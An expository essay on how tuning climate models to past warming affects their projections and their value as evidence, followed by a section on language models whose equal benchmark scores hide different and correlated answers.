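Restoring the match by changing sensitivity had a much larger effect on future warming. To compensate for the extra 0.5 watts, sensitivity had to rise by at least 2 °C, to an average of 5.2 °C. The increase had to be this large because warming over a century depends only weakly on sensitivity. In the earlier two-model formula, doubling sensitivity from 3 to 6 °C raises past warming by only 38 per cent. Sensitivity matters more over the longer term, as the ocean catches up, so these simulations warmed far more by 2100.

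Knutti considered other ways to restore the match, such as lower ocean heat uptake, but expected any revision to that uptake to be at most a few tenths of a watt per square metre. The most likely explanation seemed to be that the real aerosol effect was smaller than in most aerosol models. If it was not, the agreement between the CMIP3 models and the observed warming would be partly spurious.

Later estimates support some of that concern. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put aerosol forcing for 2005 to 2014 at about −1.3 watts per square metre, which suggests that CMIP3 models with only the direct effect left out more than 0.5 watts per square metre of cooling. Scientists have revised their estimates of other forcings too, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the agreement was spurious.

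### What happens as the air gets cleaner

*Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* points out that aerosol cooling and cloud feedback offset each other while aerosols and greenhouse gases both increase. Clean-air laws have been ending the rise in aerosols. Watson-Parris and Smith (2022), in *Large uncertainty in future warming due to aerosol forcing*, estimated how this affects projections that all match the past.

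They started with a million versions of FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates temperature from emissions. They kept the 3,751 that were consistent with observed temperatures since 1850, ocean heat gain since 1971 and carbon dioxide levels since 1750. This is tuning by selection, as in the derivation. They then compared versions with weak aerosol forcing, around −0.5 watts per square metre, to versions with strong forcing, around −1.5, under the same scenarios of steep emissions cuts.

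| Scenario | Weak aerosol forcing | Strong aerosol forcing |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6, designed to limit warming to 2 °C | Better than even chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Even chance of staying just below 2 °C |
| SSP1-1.9, designed to limit warming to 1.5 °C | Even chance of returning below 1.0 °C by 2100 | Better than even chance of exceeding 1.5 °C |

All the versions had passed the same historical tests, yet the groups differ by about half a degree in either scenario. The versions with strong aerosol forcing were cooler than average before 2000 and warmed faster than average after 2020, because the aerosol cooling had masked their higher sensitivity.

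Matching the past ties sensitivity and aerosol forcing together while leaving both uncertain. Watson-Parris and Smith found that measuring sensitivity much more precisely would improve projections about as much as measuring aerosol forcing more precisely. Ruling out strong aerosol forcing would also rule out high sensitivity, but confirming strong forcing would leave a wide range of sensitivities possible. A proposed limit of −1.0 watts per square metre on the strength of aerosol forcing would lower the upper estimate of warming in SSP1-2.6 from 2.2 to 1.7 °C, although scientists dispute that limit.

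Climate sensitivity, which aerosols helped to mask, still affects long-term warming when greenhouse emissions are high, even if aerosols themselves are irrelevant in that case, as some scientists have thought.

Persad, Samset and Wilcox (2022), in *Aerosols must be part of climate risk assessments*, estimated that changes in aerosols could add as much as 0.5 °C to global warming within 20 to 30 years. The uncertainty about aerosol levels in 2050 is as large as their increase since pre-industrial times, so models that agree today could diverge well before 2100, by an amount that depends on pollution policy.

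Cleaner air should also help scientists learn which models were right. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) argues that aerosol emissions have made it hard to infer sensitivity from the temperature record, and that their decline should make the warming from carbon dioxide easier to detect. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) reports that the planet reflected an unusually small share of sunlight in 2023, partly because there were fewer low clouds. Natural variation, cloud feedback and a decline in aerosols could each have contributed, and separating them may still take time. If natural variation was not the only cause, the extra heat may persist, and sensitivity may lie towards the upper end of current estimates.

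### A period in which agreement should carry over better

Researchers can also look for a stretch of the past that resembles the future more closely. Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, used the years since 1981. Global aerosol cooling in the CMIP6 models changed by only about 0.01 °C per decade over this period, while observed warming was about 0.19 °C per decade. The models therefore warmed by different amounts mostly because they responded differently to greenhouse gases.

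In the CMIP6 models, warming since 1850 correlates only weakly with sensitivity, but the warming trend from 1981 to 2017 correlates at 0.82 with the transient climate response. Under a high-emissions scenario, that trend correlates at 0.92 with warming by the middle of this century and at 0.86 with warming by its end. By the formula, these last two correlations correspond to a narrowing of 61 and 49 per cent.

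Another calculation by Tokarska and colleagues provides a check on the formula. For the slightly shorter period from 1981 to 2014, which more models covered, the correlation with the transient response was 0.74, which should narrow the spread by 33 per cent. Taking the observed trend into account narrowed the likely range by only 21 per cent, from 1.55–2.55 °C to 1.20–1.99 °C. Some shortfall is expected because natural variation makes the observed trend an inexact target. The middle estimate also fell, from 1.95 to 1.60 °C, because many of the CMIP6 models had warmed too fast.

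Besides aerosols, tuning may also explain why the correlation is weak for the full record since 1850. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, argue that developers have already "used" long-term warming by releasing only models that match it well. If every finished model has nearly the same y, researchers need the untuned versions to measure how strongly y and z varied together before tuning, but modelling centres rarely publish them.

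A published ρ can also arise by chance, because researchers often have only 10 to 40 models and thousands of quantities to compare. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) illustrates this with imaginary models that produce only random numbers. One hundred random results per model give 4,950 pairs. With ten models, about one unrelated pair in twenty has a correlation stronger than 0.63, so a search through all the pairs would find around 250 of these. A researcher therefore needs a physical reason to expect the two quantities to vary together.

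### An error that all the models share

The formula describes the spread among models and does not measure their error. If they all make the same mistake, tuning can give them a narrow range of predictions that excludes the right answer.

Sanderson and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 versions each of two simple climate models, one with a single-layer ocean and one with an added deep layer that warms slowly. In both, the forcing rose for 140 years and then stayed constant for another 140. Warming after 70 years predicted warming after 140 years well in both models, because the forcing was still rising in the same way. It also predicted warming after 280 years well in the single-layer model, but much less well in the two-layer model. Two versions of the two-layer model could warm equally in the first 70 years with different shares of fast and slow warming, and only the slow part continued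 for long after the forcing levelled off.

Scientists who had only the single-layer model would find a correlation close to 1 and make a confident prediction for year 280. That prediction could be precise but wrong if the real planet has a deep ocean. A strong correlation may even be a warning sign that the models share a simple structure, which gives them fewer ways to differ. Sanderson and colleagues consider a relation safer when it extends the same trend under similar forcing than when it uses a short-term response, such as the seasonal cycle, to predict a long-term one.

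Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, trace the problem to a seldom-stated assumption that the real planet can be treated as one more model from the same population. They propose allowing the planet to follow a line with a different slope and intercept from the models' line, and to lie further from its line than the models do from theirs. Both changes add uncertainty to the (1 − ρ²) term. Researchers have to judge how much to add from their understanding of the physics, because comparing the models cannot reveal an error they all share. Leaving out this added uncertainty amounts to assuming that the models have no common bias and include every relevant process.

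The relation that Tokarska and colleagues used turned out to involve such an error. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, first reproduced the relation across 59 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. The observed trend from 1981 to 2014 implied an equilibrium sensitivity of 2.7 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. But the models generally warm the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean over this period, whereas observations show cooling there. Feedbacks in those regions strongly amplify warming, so the cooling there slowed global warming.

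To measure the effect, Armour and colleagues examined eight models whose atmospheres had also been run with observed sea temperatures. In those runs, even models with high long-term sensitivity responded weakly enough to be consistent with the observed warming rate. The recent trend is therefore compatible with higher sensitivities than the original relation allowed, and Armour and colleagues conclude that the trend provides very little information about sensitivity. The relation had a sound physical basis and had held in two generations of models, but this did not protect it against an error that both generations shared. The IPCC had used studies of this kind to help justify lowering its upper limits for sensitivity.

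### When tuning breaks the correlation

The derivation treats tuning as selection among existing models, but most teams adjust their models instead, and the result then depends on what they change. Suppose the untuned models vary widely in s, the effect of sensitivity, and 0.3 times as much in c, the effect of aerosol cooling. The target is again past warming, y = s − c, and the off-target quantity is warming once aerosols no longer matter, z = s. The correlation between y and z is 0.96, so by the formula, tuning should narrow the spread of z by 71 per cent.

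If each team changes its model's sensitivity until past warming matches, the spread of z falls by 70 per cent, almost exactly as predicted. But it is much easier to choose a different aerosol dataset than to change sensitivity. If every team changes only the aerosol cooling, all the models match past warming, but the spread of z does not change. The correlation was high because the untuned models differed mainly in sensitivity, so it gave no information about the effect of changing something else.

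In this example, the teams' adjustments make aerosol cooling vary more than three times as widely between the models as it did at the start. A reader who knew the original and final settings could see from this that the models had come to agree on the tuned quantity in a way that did not improve their agreement on z.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a statistical relation tends to break down once people use it for control. A good y is evidence of a good z as long as the usual way to get a good y also gives a good z. Tuning favors any change that improves y, including changes that have no effect on z or make it worse. GFDL's three versions of CM3 show how much z can vary among models that agree on y. They matched on present-day climate but not on twentieth-century warming.

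Publishing an emergent constraint could encourage such changes. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* warns that modelling groups may, consciously or not, adjust new models to stay within the range supported by an earlier constraint. Suppose a group adds the effect of scarce nitrogen on plant growth, which reduces the carbon that land can store in future. To keep carbon storage near the earlier estimate, the group might make plants respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. The new model would then agree with the old ones because of an added error. The review had found no case of this by 2020.

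A correlation can also fail in new models even if nobody tuned to it. Most of the measurable quantities found to be strongly related to climate sensitivity in CMIP5 predicted it less well in CMIP6, largely because modelling groups had changed how they represented clouds. Relations found across versions of a single model have a similar weakness. The effect of clouds on outgoing heat was closely related to sensitivity across versions of the British model HadCM3, but not across models from different centres. Anyone who uses ρ to judge how far agreement will carry over therefore needs to check whether the models used to estimate it differed in the same ways as the models they are now judging.

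## Can a result used for tuning also count as evidence?

Matching past warming may be a reason to trust a model even if it does little to narrow the model's projections. Many climate scientists hold that the match is no reason for trust if modellers tuned the model to that warming. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, cite the IPCC's 2007 chapter on model evaluation as an example. There the IPCC advised that, once modellers have tuned a model to an observation, "the agreement with that observation cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

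A flexible enough model would have matched whatever temperatures scientists had recorded. If the planet had warmed by 0.4 °C instead of 0.7 °C, the less sensitive model in the earlier worked example could have matched that too, with an aerosol forcing of about −1.5 watts per square metre instead of −0.6. Both values were consistent with the evidence at the time.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, trace the same intuition in astronomy. The planets sometimes appear to reverse direction in the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory needed adjusting to fit these reversals, whereas Copernicus's theory explains them by its basic geometry, so people have thought that the reversals support Copernicus's theory more. The philosopher John Worrall turned this intuition into a rule against double-counting. Under this rule, data that fix a theory's free parameters support the resulting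 version over its other versions, but they don't support the theory itself.

### A straight line against a curve

Steele and Werndl reply that the rule fails under Bayesian reasoning, in which a result supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first. They treat a model with unsettled parameters as a family of versions, one for each combination of values. Their example compares a family of straight lines with a family of quadratic curves:

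L: y = at + b + error

Q: y = at² + b + error.

Both a and b can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 versions.

Suppose someone measures y at t = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 5, 8 and 11, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The probability of these data under a given version is proportional to e<sup>−S/2</sup>, where S is the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the measurements. The table lists e<sup>−S/2</sup> as the fit, so a perfect match scores 1.

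| Version | Predictions | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Line, a = 3, b = 2 | 5, 8, 11 | 1.00 |
| Line, a = 2, b = 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 0.37 |
| Quadratic, a = 1, b = 3 | 4, 7, 12 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic, a = 1, b = 4 | 5, 8, 13 | 0.14 |
| Average of all 16 lines | | 0.124 |
| Average of all 16 quadratics | | 0.024 |

Tuning compares the versions within a family. If every line was equally plausible beforehand, the measurements raise the probability of the best one, given that some line is correct, from 1 in 16 to about 1 in 2. The same measurements also bear on the choice between the families, because the probability of the data under a whole family is an average over its versions:

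Pr(data | L) = sum over all lines of Pr(data | line) × Pr(line | L).

The last factor is how plausible each line was before the measurements. If plausibility was equal throughout, the data favour the lines by about 5 to 1. The same three measurements have therefore fixed the parameters and supported the lines over the other family, which Worrall's rule forbids.

The result can reverse if some parameter values are more plausible than others. Suppose that earlier work had given a = 1 a probability of 85 per cent in both families, and each of the other values 5 per cent. The lines that fit well then have low prior probability, and the data favour the quadratics by about 3 to 1, although no quadratic fits as well as the best line. A family can gain support by fitting better on average or by fitting with more plausible parameter values.

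The calculation also addresses the worry about flexibility. A third family might have one version for every combination of three whole numbers from 1 to 20. For any such set of measurements, one of its 8,000 versions would match perfectly, but nearly all the others would fit badly. If all the versions are equally plausible, the family's average fit is 0.002, and the data favour the lines over it by about 60 to 1. Steele and Werndl gave their own two families the same number of parameters to keep this issue separate.

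Despite the name, double-counting in Steele and Werndl's sense uses the data once, for two purposes. Using the data twice for the same purpose would be a mistake. Multiplying the 5 to 1 by itself, for example, would give a spurious 28 to 1. Steele and Werndl compare this mistake to that of a detective who suspects a rich guest because of an expensive earring found at the scene, and then treats the earring as further proof of the guest's guilt.

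Worrall's rule does hold in one special case, when the measurements contain no error. The first two measurements, 5 and 8, then leave only one line (a = 3, b = 2) and one quadratic (a = 1, b = 4). Each family has lost 15 of its 16 versions, so these measurements do not support one family over the other. The third measurement, 11, was not needed for tuning, and it alone separates the families by ruling out the quadratic, which predicted 13. Steele and Werndl give a similar example with three parameters and suggest that the intuition behind the rule may come from such cases. With random error, no version is strictly ruled out, and every measurement both adjusts the parameters and helps to choose between families.

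### The aerosol cases

Steele and Werndl argue that climate scientists already use the same data for both tuning and evidence. In a 2002 study, Harvey and Kaufmann compared simulations that included both natural and human influences on climate with simulations that included only human ones. They varied the aerosol forcing from 0 to −3 watts per square metre and the climate sensitivity from 1 to 5 °C, then checked the results against observed temperatures for the globe and each hemisphere, and against the temperature difference between the hemispheres. All the simulations in the best-fitting group included natural influences and had aerosol forcings between 0 and −1.5. The same temperature record had thus been used to narrow the range of aerosol forcing and to support the simulations with natural influences over those without.

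Tuning does not always produce such support. In 2002 and 2003, Knutti and colleagues tuned two families of simpler climate models to surface and ocean warming. One family had five versions of the ocean and no explicit carbon cycle, and the other had ten different versions of the ocean and a carbon cycle. The researchers assumed beforehand that the aerosol effect on clouds was probably around −1 watt per square metre. In both families, the versions that fitted had values between about −1.5 and 0.2. The families fitted equally well with equally plausible values, so the data did not favour either. Steele and Werndl note that if one family had needed values between −2.7 and −1 to fit, the data would have favoured the other.

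The same test applies to the two models with sensitivities of 2 and 4.5 °C, which match the past warming equally well. The less sensitive model needs an aerosol forcing of −0.6 W/m², at the edge of the IPCC's 2007 range, and the more sensitive one needs −1.3, close to the best estimate of −1.2. On those figures, the warming record supports the more sensitive model. But if the ocean takes up less heat, as Schwartz and colleagues estimated, the models need −1.0 and −1.7, and most of that advantage disappears. The match therefore counts as evidence here, but only as weak evidence.

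The aerosol estimate also has to come from evidence other than the temperature record. The National Center for Atmospheric Research limited its model's aerosol forcing partly because very strong forcing seemed hard to reconcile with the observed warming. Anyone who started from that limit and then tested the model against the observed warming would be using the same evidence twice.

Attribution studies provide a more successful example of using the same data for tuning and as evidence. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) describes how Stone and colleagues explained global temperatures from 1940 to 2005 by scaling the warming and cooling patterns associated with greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanoes and the sun. Including or omitting each of the four patterns gives 16 families of models. The best fit needed the greenhouse gas, sulphate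 and volcanic patterns, and the scaling factor for each was clearly different from zero. Stone and colleagues therefore used the same temperatures to estimate the size of each response and to show that both human and natural influences were necessary.

Steele and Werndl accept that scientists are right to distrust tuning that patches a faulty model with an implausible adjustment. Scientists then have to weigh the better fit against the loss of physical plausibility. But Steele and Werndl object to treating all tuning as if it were of this kind.

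### Better than a rival, or good enough to trust?

So far the data have favoured one family over another, which Steele and Werndl call comparative confirmation. Policymakers usually want to know whether a model is reliable, and not merely whether it beats a rival. Non-comparative confirmation compares a model M with everything else that might be true:

support for M = Pr(data | M) ÷ Pr(data | not M).

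"Not M" includes the other known models and a catch-all hypothesis that no known model is right. The calculation therefore requires the probability of the observed warming under theories that nobody has thought of.

Scientists disagree about how serious this problem is. Steele and Werndl read Knutti and colleagues as claiming that the good fit of their 2003 models raised confidence in the models' predictions, since the models could easily have failed to fit. Stainforth and colleagues argued that future climate will be a state nobody has observed, so past data can't calibrate or confirm a model of it. Some scientists point out that climate models reproduce changes in temperature much better than absolute temperatures, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. The processes behind those errors might matter more as the planet warms.

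The simple example shows how past data can become irrelevant. A curve that follows the best line up to t = 3 and then levels off fits the three measurements perfectly. If such a curve is as plausible as the line, the measurements don't support one prediction for t = 10 over the other. Holding back the third measurement as an independent check would not help, because the line and the curve have the same value there too. Steele and Werndl therefore regard separating tuning data from test data as the wrong way to address doubts about the future.

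### Why a successful prediction may count for more

Philosophers call a match between theory and data accommodation if the theory's builders arranged it, and prediction if they did not. The survey *State of the field* describes predictivism as the view that successful predictions generally give better support than accommodation. In *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, Frisch (2014) holds a weak form of this view, on which in some cases, including climate models, predicting a result supports a model more than accommodating it does. He rejects both the claim that tuning data are worthless as evidence and Steele and Werndl's claim that tuning is simply hypothesis testing.

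Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, argues that some features that make a model good are "epistemically opaque", meaning hard to detect directly. A climate model contains so many interacting formulas that nobody can tell by inspecting them whether the whole represents the climate well. A successful prediction can reveal such quality indirectly.

Suppose that half of all models are sound and half have hidden flaws. With enough tuning, every sound model and nine in ten flawed ones match the warming record. A match then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50 to only 53 per cent. Now suppose instead that developers finish their models without using the record, and that eight in ten sound models match it but only two in ten flawed ones do. In this case, a match raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

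In this example, a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a tuned match only because nobody can tell by inspection which models are sound, and tuning helps flawed models more than sound ones. If inspection could reveal the flaws, it would matter little whether a model matched through tuning or prediction. A tuned match is still some evidence that a model is sound, because one in ten flawed models fails to match even after tuning. Frisch (2019), in *Calibration, Validation, and Confirmation*, likewise concludes that data used to tune a complex simulation confirm it less than data it successfully predicts.

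Steele and Werndl's calculation and Frisch's argument can be reconciled. The Bayesian average requires knowing how well every version in a model family fits the data. Harvey and Kaufmann could find this out because their climate model was simple enough to run across the whole range of forcings and sensitivities. A centre with a full climate model can run only a few versions, and outsiders usually see only the one it releases. They can't tell whether most versions would have matched the data or whether the developers found a rare combination of settings that did. For full climate models, Frisch's position is therefore more useful.

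Statisticians use cross-validation to test a model on data not used to tune it, without permanently setting any aside. They leave out one measurement, tune to the rest, predict the missing one, and repeat this for each measurement. In the example with 5, 8 and 11, the best line predicts every missing measurement exactly, while the best quadratics miss by 1, 1 and 2. Steele and Werndl point out that this still double-counts, since every measurement is used for both tuning and testing. Cross-validation also assumes that the measurements are independent and come from the same unchanging process, which is hard to defend for a century of rising temperatures.

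### Knutti's reading of the match as a constraint

Knutti views a model's match with the century's warming as a constraint rather than a successful prediction. On this view, modellers could still use the warming record to develop their models, as they already do with average sea ice cover and the strength and timing of El Niño. The record would limit which combinations of settings are acceptable.

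On this reading, the trade-off Kiehl found is neither surprising nor a fault, because the temperature record constrains sensitivity and forcing only in combination. Agreement with the record then means only that a model and its assumed forcing together offer a consistent explanation of the warming. Knutti added that reproducing only the century's global temperature does not make a model correct.

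In Bayesian terms, the CMIP3 models would be a sample from a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of settings given the observations. Knutti warned against taking this literally. To build such a distribution, a researcher must decide how plausible each combination is before considering the observations, draw many versions accordingly, and weight them by their fit. Watson-Parris and Smith came close to this when they selected from a million versions of a simple model.

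CMIP3 collected the models each centre already had, so they share biases and do not cover the full uncertainty. Some also perform worse than others, and it is unclear how plausible each one was to begin with. So if eight models in ten warm by more than 3 °C, that does not make the probability of that much warming 80 per cent. A simple count would also give extra weight to any centre that contributed several similar models.

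### What agreement among many models adds

A tuned match can support a single model even if agreement among many such models adds no further support. On the common view, tuned matches are worthless as evidence, so twenty are worth no more than one. Under Steele and Werndl's argument, an individual match can count for more, but agreement among many still adds little. They compare families of models and do not discuss agreement across a collection such as CMIP, so what follows is an inference from their rule.

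The observed warming is one piece of evidence, however many teams match it. Counting each match as a separate success would repeat the error that turned 5 to 1 into 28 to 1. Moreover, when models fit a tuning target equally well with equally plausible settings, the target gives no reason to prefer any of them, even though they may differ widely in sensitivity.

The record can still support a feature shared by all the matching models if models without that feature fail to match even after tuning. Stone and colleagues could not adequately reproduce the temperatures without greenhouse gases, however they scaled the effects of volcanoes and the sun. That failure makes the success of the other models informative. Another tuned model that includes greenhouse gases would add very little evidence.

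Frisch's argument suggests a similar conclusion. If ten teams use the same cloud physics, and the earlier figures for sound and flawed models apply to that physics, one tuned match multiplies the odds that the physics is sound by 1.1. Ten tuned matches multiply the odds by 2.9, even if the teams' results are otherwise independent, while a single successful prediction multiplies them by 4. Knutti also treats agreement on past warming as weak evidence, since matching the record is part of how a model qualifies for the collection.

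Nobody could tune models directly to an off-target quantity such as warming by 2100, so agreement on it has to be judged differently. The philosopher Wendy Parker examined this kind of agreement in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). It would be good evidence if at least one model were very likely to be right, because all the models give the same answer. Scientists might establish this by building a collection of models that covered every plausible way the climate could behave, or by showing that similar collections had usually included a correct answer. CMIP was not designed to cover the full range of possibilities, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

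The models can also be treated like members of a jury. Suppose that ten models each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the models err independently. If all ten give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are about 58 to 1. If they all make the same errors, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, the same as for a single model. Models can share errors, as they did when they wrongly simulated warming in the eastern tropical Pacific.

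Parker concluded that, on the arguments considered, agreement among present models about an interesting hypothesis does not show that the hypothesis is likely to be true, justify a significant increase in scientists' confidence, or make their evidence more secure. Dethier, responding to Parker, attributes the problem to the use of agreement as a measure, not to the models themselves, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. One such way is to scale each forcing's pattern to the observations, which requires more from the models than agreement.

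Climate scientists have also begun to abandon "model democracy", which gives every model's projection equal weight. In *Climate Science*, Parker (2024) links this change to judging models by their fitness for a particular purpose. For estimates of past warming, Parker uses the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account of agreement, in which a new result adds support if it rules out a competing explanation for the agreement so far. Independent teams that analyse thermometer records with different methods can rule out the possibility that one team's method created the trend. When climate models match the warming record, tuning is an obvious competing explanation. A match by another model tuned to the same record does not rule out that explanation, but a match by a model whose developers made their decisions without using the record would count against it.

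## Do language models with equal benchmark scores give the same answers?

Climate models can reproduce the same warming because two physical effects offset each other. Benchmark scores allow a simpler kind of compensation. A score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so a correct answer in law can offset a wrong one in chemistry. Two models with equal scores may therefore answer many questions differently.

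### How much disagreement equal scores allow

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly. They agree on every question if they get the same ones right and choose the same wrong answers on the rest. They disagree most, on 40 per cent of the questions, if they never fail the same one, because each is then wrong on 20 per cent while the other is right.

In general, if both models have accuracy a, and both are right on a share b of the questions, then

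disagreement = 2(a − b) + d(1 − 2a + b).

The term 2(a − b) is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. The last bracket is the share that both get wrong, and d is the fraction of those where the two wrong answers differ.

If the models' errors are independent, the share of questions both get right, b, is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Exactly one model is right on 32 per cent of the questions, and both are wrong on 4 per cent. With ten options per question, and wrong answers spread evenly over the nine wrong options, two models that are both wrong pick the same answer one time in nine. They therefore give different wrong answers on about 3.6 per cent of the questions, and disagree on 32 + 3.6, or about 36 per cent, in total.

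| Accuracy of both models | Possible disagreement | Disagreement with independent errors, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0–80% | 62% |
| 70% | 0–60% | 50% |
| 80% | 0–40% | 36% |
| 90% | 0–20% | 19% |

Higher scores limit how often two models can disagree, but models that are each 90 per cent right can still give different answers to one question in five.

### What Yang and Wang found

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models in pairs and calculated the share of questions on which the two models gave different answers. They used two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most of them with ten options, and GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They got the models' answers from the creators of MMLU-Pro and from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same tests.

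| Pairs compared | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Pairs with similar accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Pairs of models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

Even the most similar pair of strong models gave different answers to about one question in six. But the strong models disagreed less often than they would if their errors were independent. On MMLU-Pro, two equally accurate models with independent errors would each have to score about 78 per cent or more to disagree on 38 per cent of questions or fewer.

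Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between models, because every model received the same prompts and chose its answers without randomness. But a model that gives one option a probability of 51 per cent and another 49 per cent will pick the first every time, while a nearly identical model may always pick the second. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from questions on which neither model strongly favoured one option.

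### When the choice of model changes a research result

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to score essays or find side effects in medical notes. Yang and Wang used a simulation to show why a labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to the result. They generated 10,000 patients, half of whom received a drug that raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three simulated labellers recorded who had the side effect, and Yang and Wang estimated the drug's effect from each set of labels.

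| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two accurate labellers have almost the same score, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The least accurate labeller gives the estimate closest to the drug's true risk.

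Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies, replacing the human labellers with eight downloadable models, including Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-2.5-72B, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Human scorers had graded the pupils' essays, and their grades gave an estimated improvement of 0.44 in argumentative writing in social studies. With grades from eight language models, the estimate ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). All eight estimates were positive, but the largest was 84 per cent higher than the smallest. Gemma-3-27B's estimate was the closest to the human result, although gpt-oss-120B's grades correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73. Because every model's estimate was below the human one, averaging the eight would not have reproduced the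 human result.

The other study examined economic news on Russia's largest state television network. Human coders had found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad. The two gpt-oss models reproduced this finding. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced the opposite result, with officials linked more often to bad news. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B gave different answers for half of the news fragments.

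These re-analyses show that the choice of model can decide a result. They are weaker evidence about models with equal scores, because the eight models differ greatly in size and some are probably better at the task. The human labels could also contain errors, particularly in the Russian study, which relied on crowdsourced workers.

### Near-equal totals among 1,348 models

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models, enough to find pairs with almost identical scores, on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models built on Meta's Llama-3-70B, differ by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug is better at logic puzzles about three objects.

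A more extreme pair is a modified version of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini and the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Phi answered 3,253 questions correctly and DeepSeek 3,239. But on 2,158 questions, more than a third of the benchmark, exactly one of them was right. Phi got 1,086 of these right, and DeepSeek got the other 1,072.

To find out what distinguishes such models, Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which

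log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall skill + question's easiness − distance between model and question.

The fit places every model and every question on a two-dimensional map. A model that is close to a question does better on it than the model's overall skill and the question's easiness would predict. Questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. In one task, for example, the questions formed separate "Yes" and "No" groups.

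Some models' results explain this grouping. The Web of Lies task has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 49 and 51 per cent, although they were never right on the same question. This would happen if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

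Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. They estimate that this tendency raised Phi's score and lowered DeepSeek's. Removing its effect from the scores moves Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median model moves 61 places.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test on four benchmarks, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one the researchers got by scoring the text of the options instead of their letters. Answer tendencies also leave much unexplained. For 100 of the models, the map still improved predictions of held-back results after Luo and colleagues accounted for tasks and answers.

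Preferences for particular answer letters may also matter less among strong models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such a preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond overall skill. But the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

### Models also share more errors than chance predicts

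Other researchers have found that language models are surprisingly alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It looked only at those questions because two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
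|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, four options per question | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard, mostly ten options | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although no public information links the two models.

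Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness across all questions and corrected for accuracy. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their errors were independent. For two models that are each 80 per cent accurate on questions with ten options, it is 64.4 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, κ is 15.6 ÷ 35.6, or 0.44. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independence predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near-tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

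Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that κ rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BBH.

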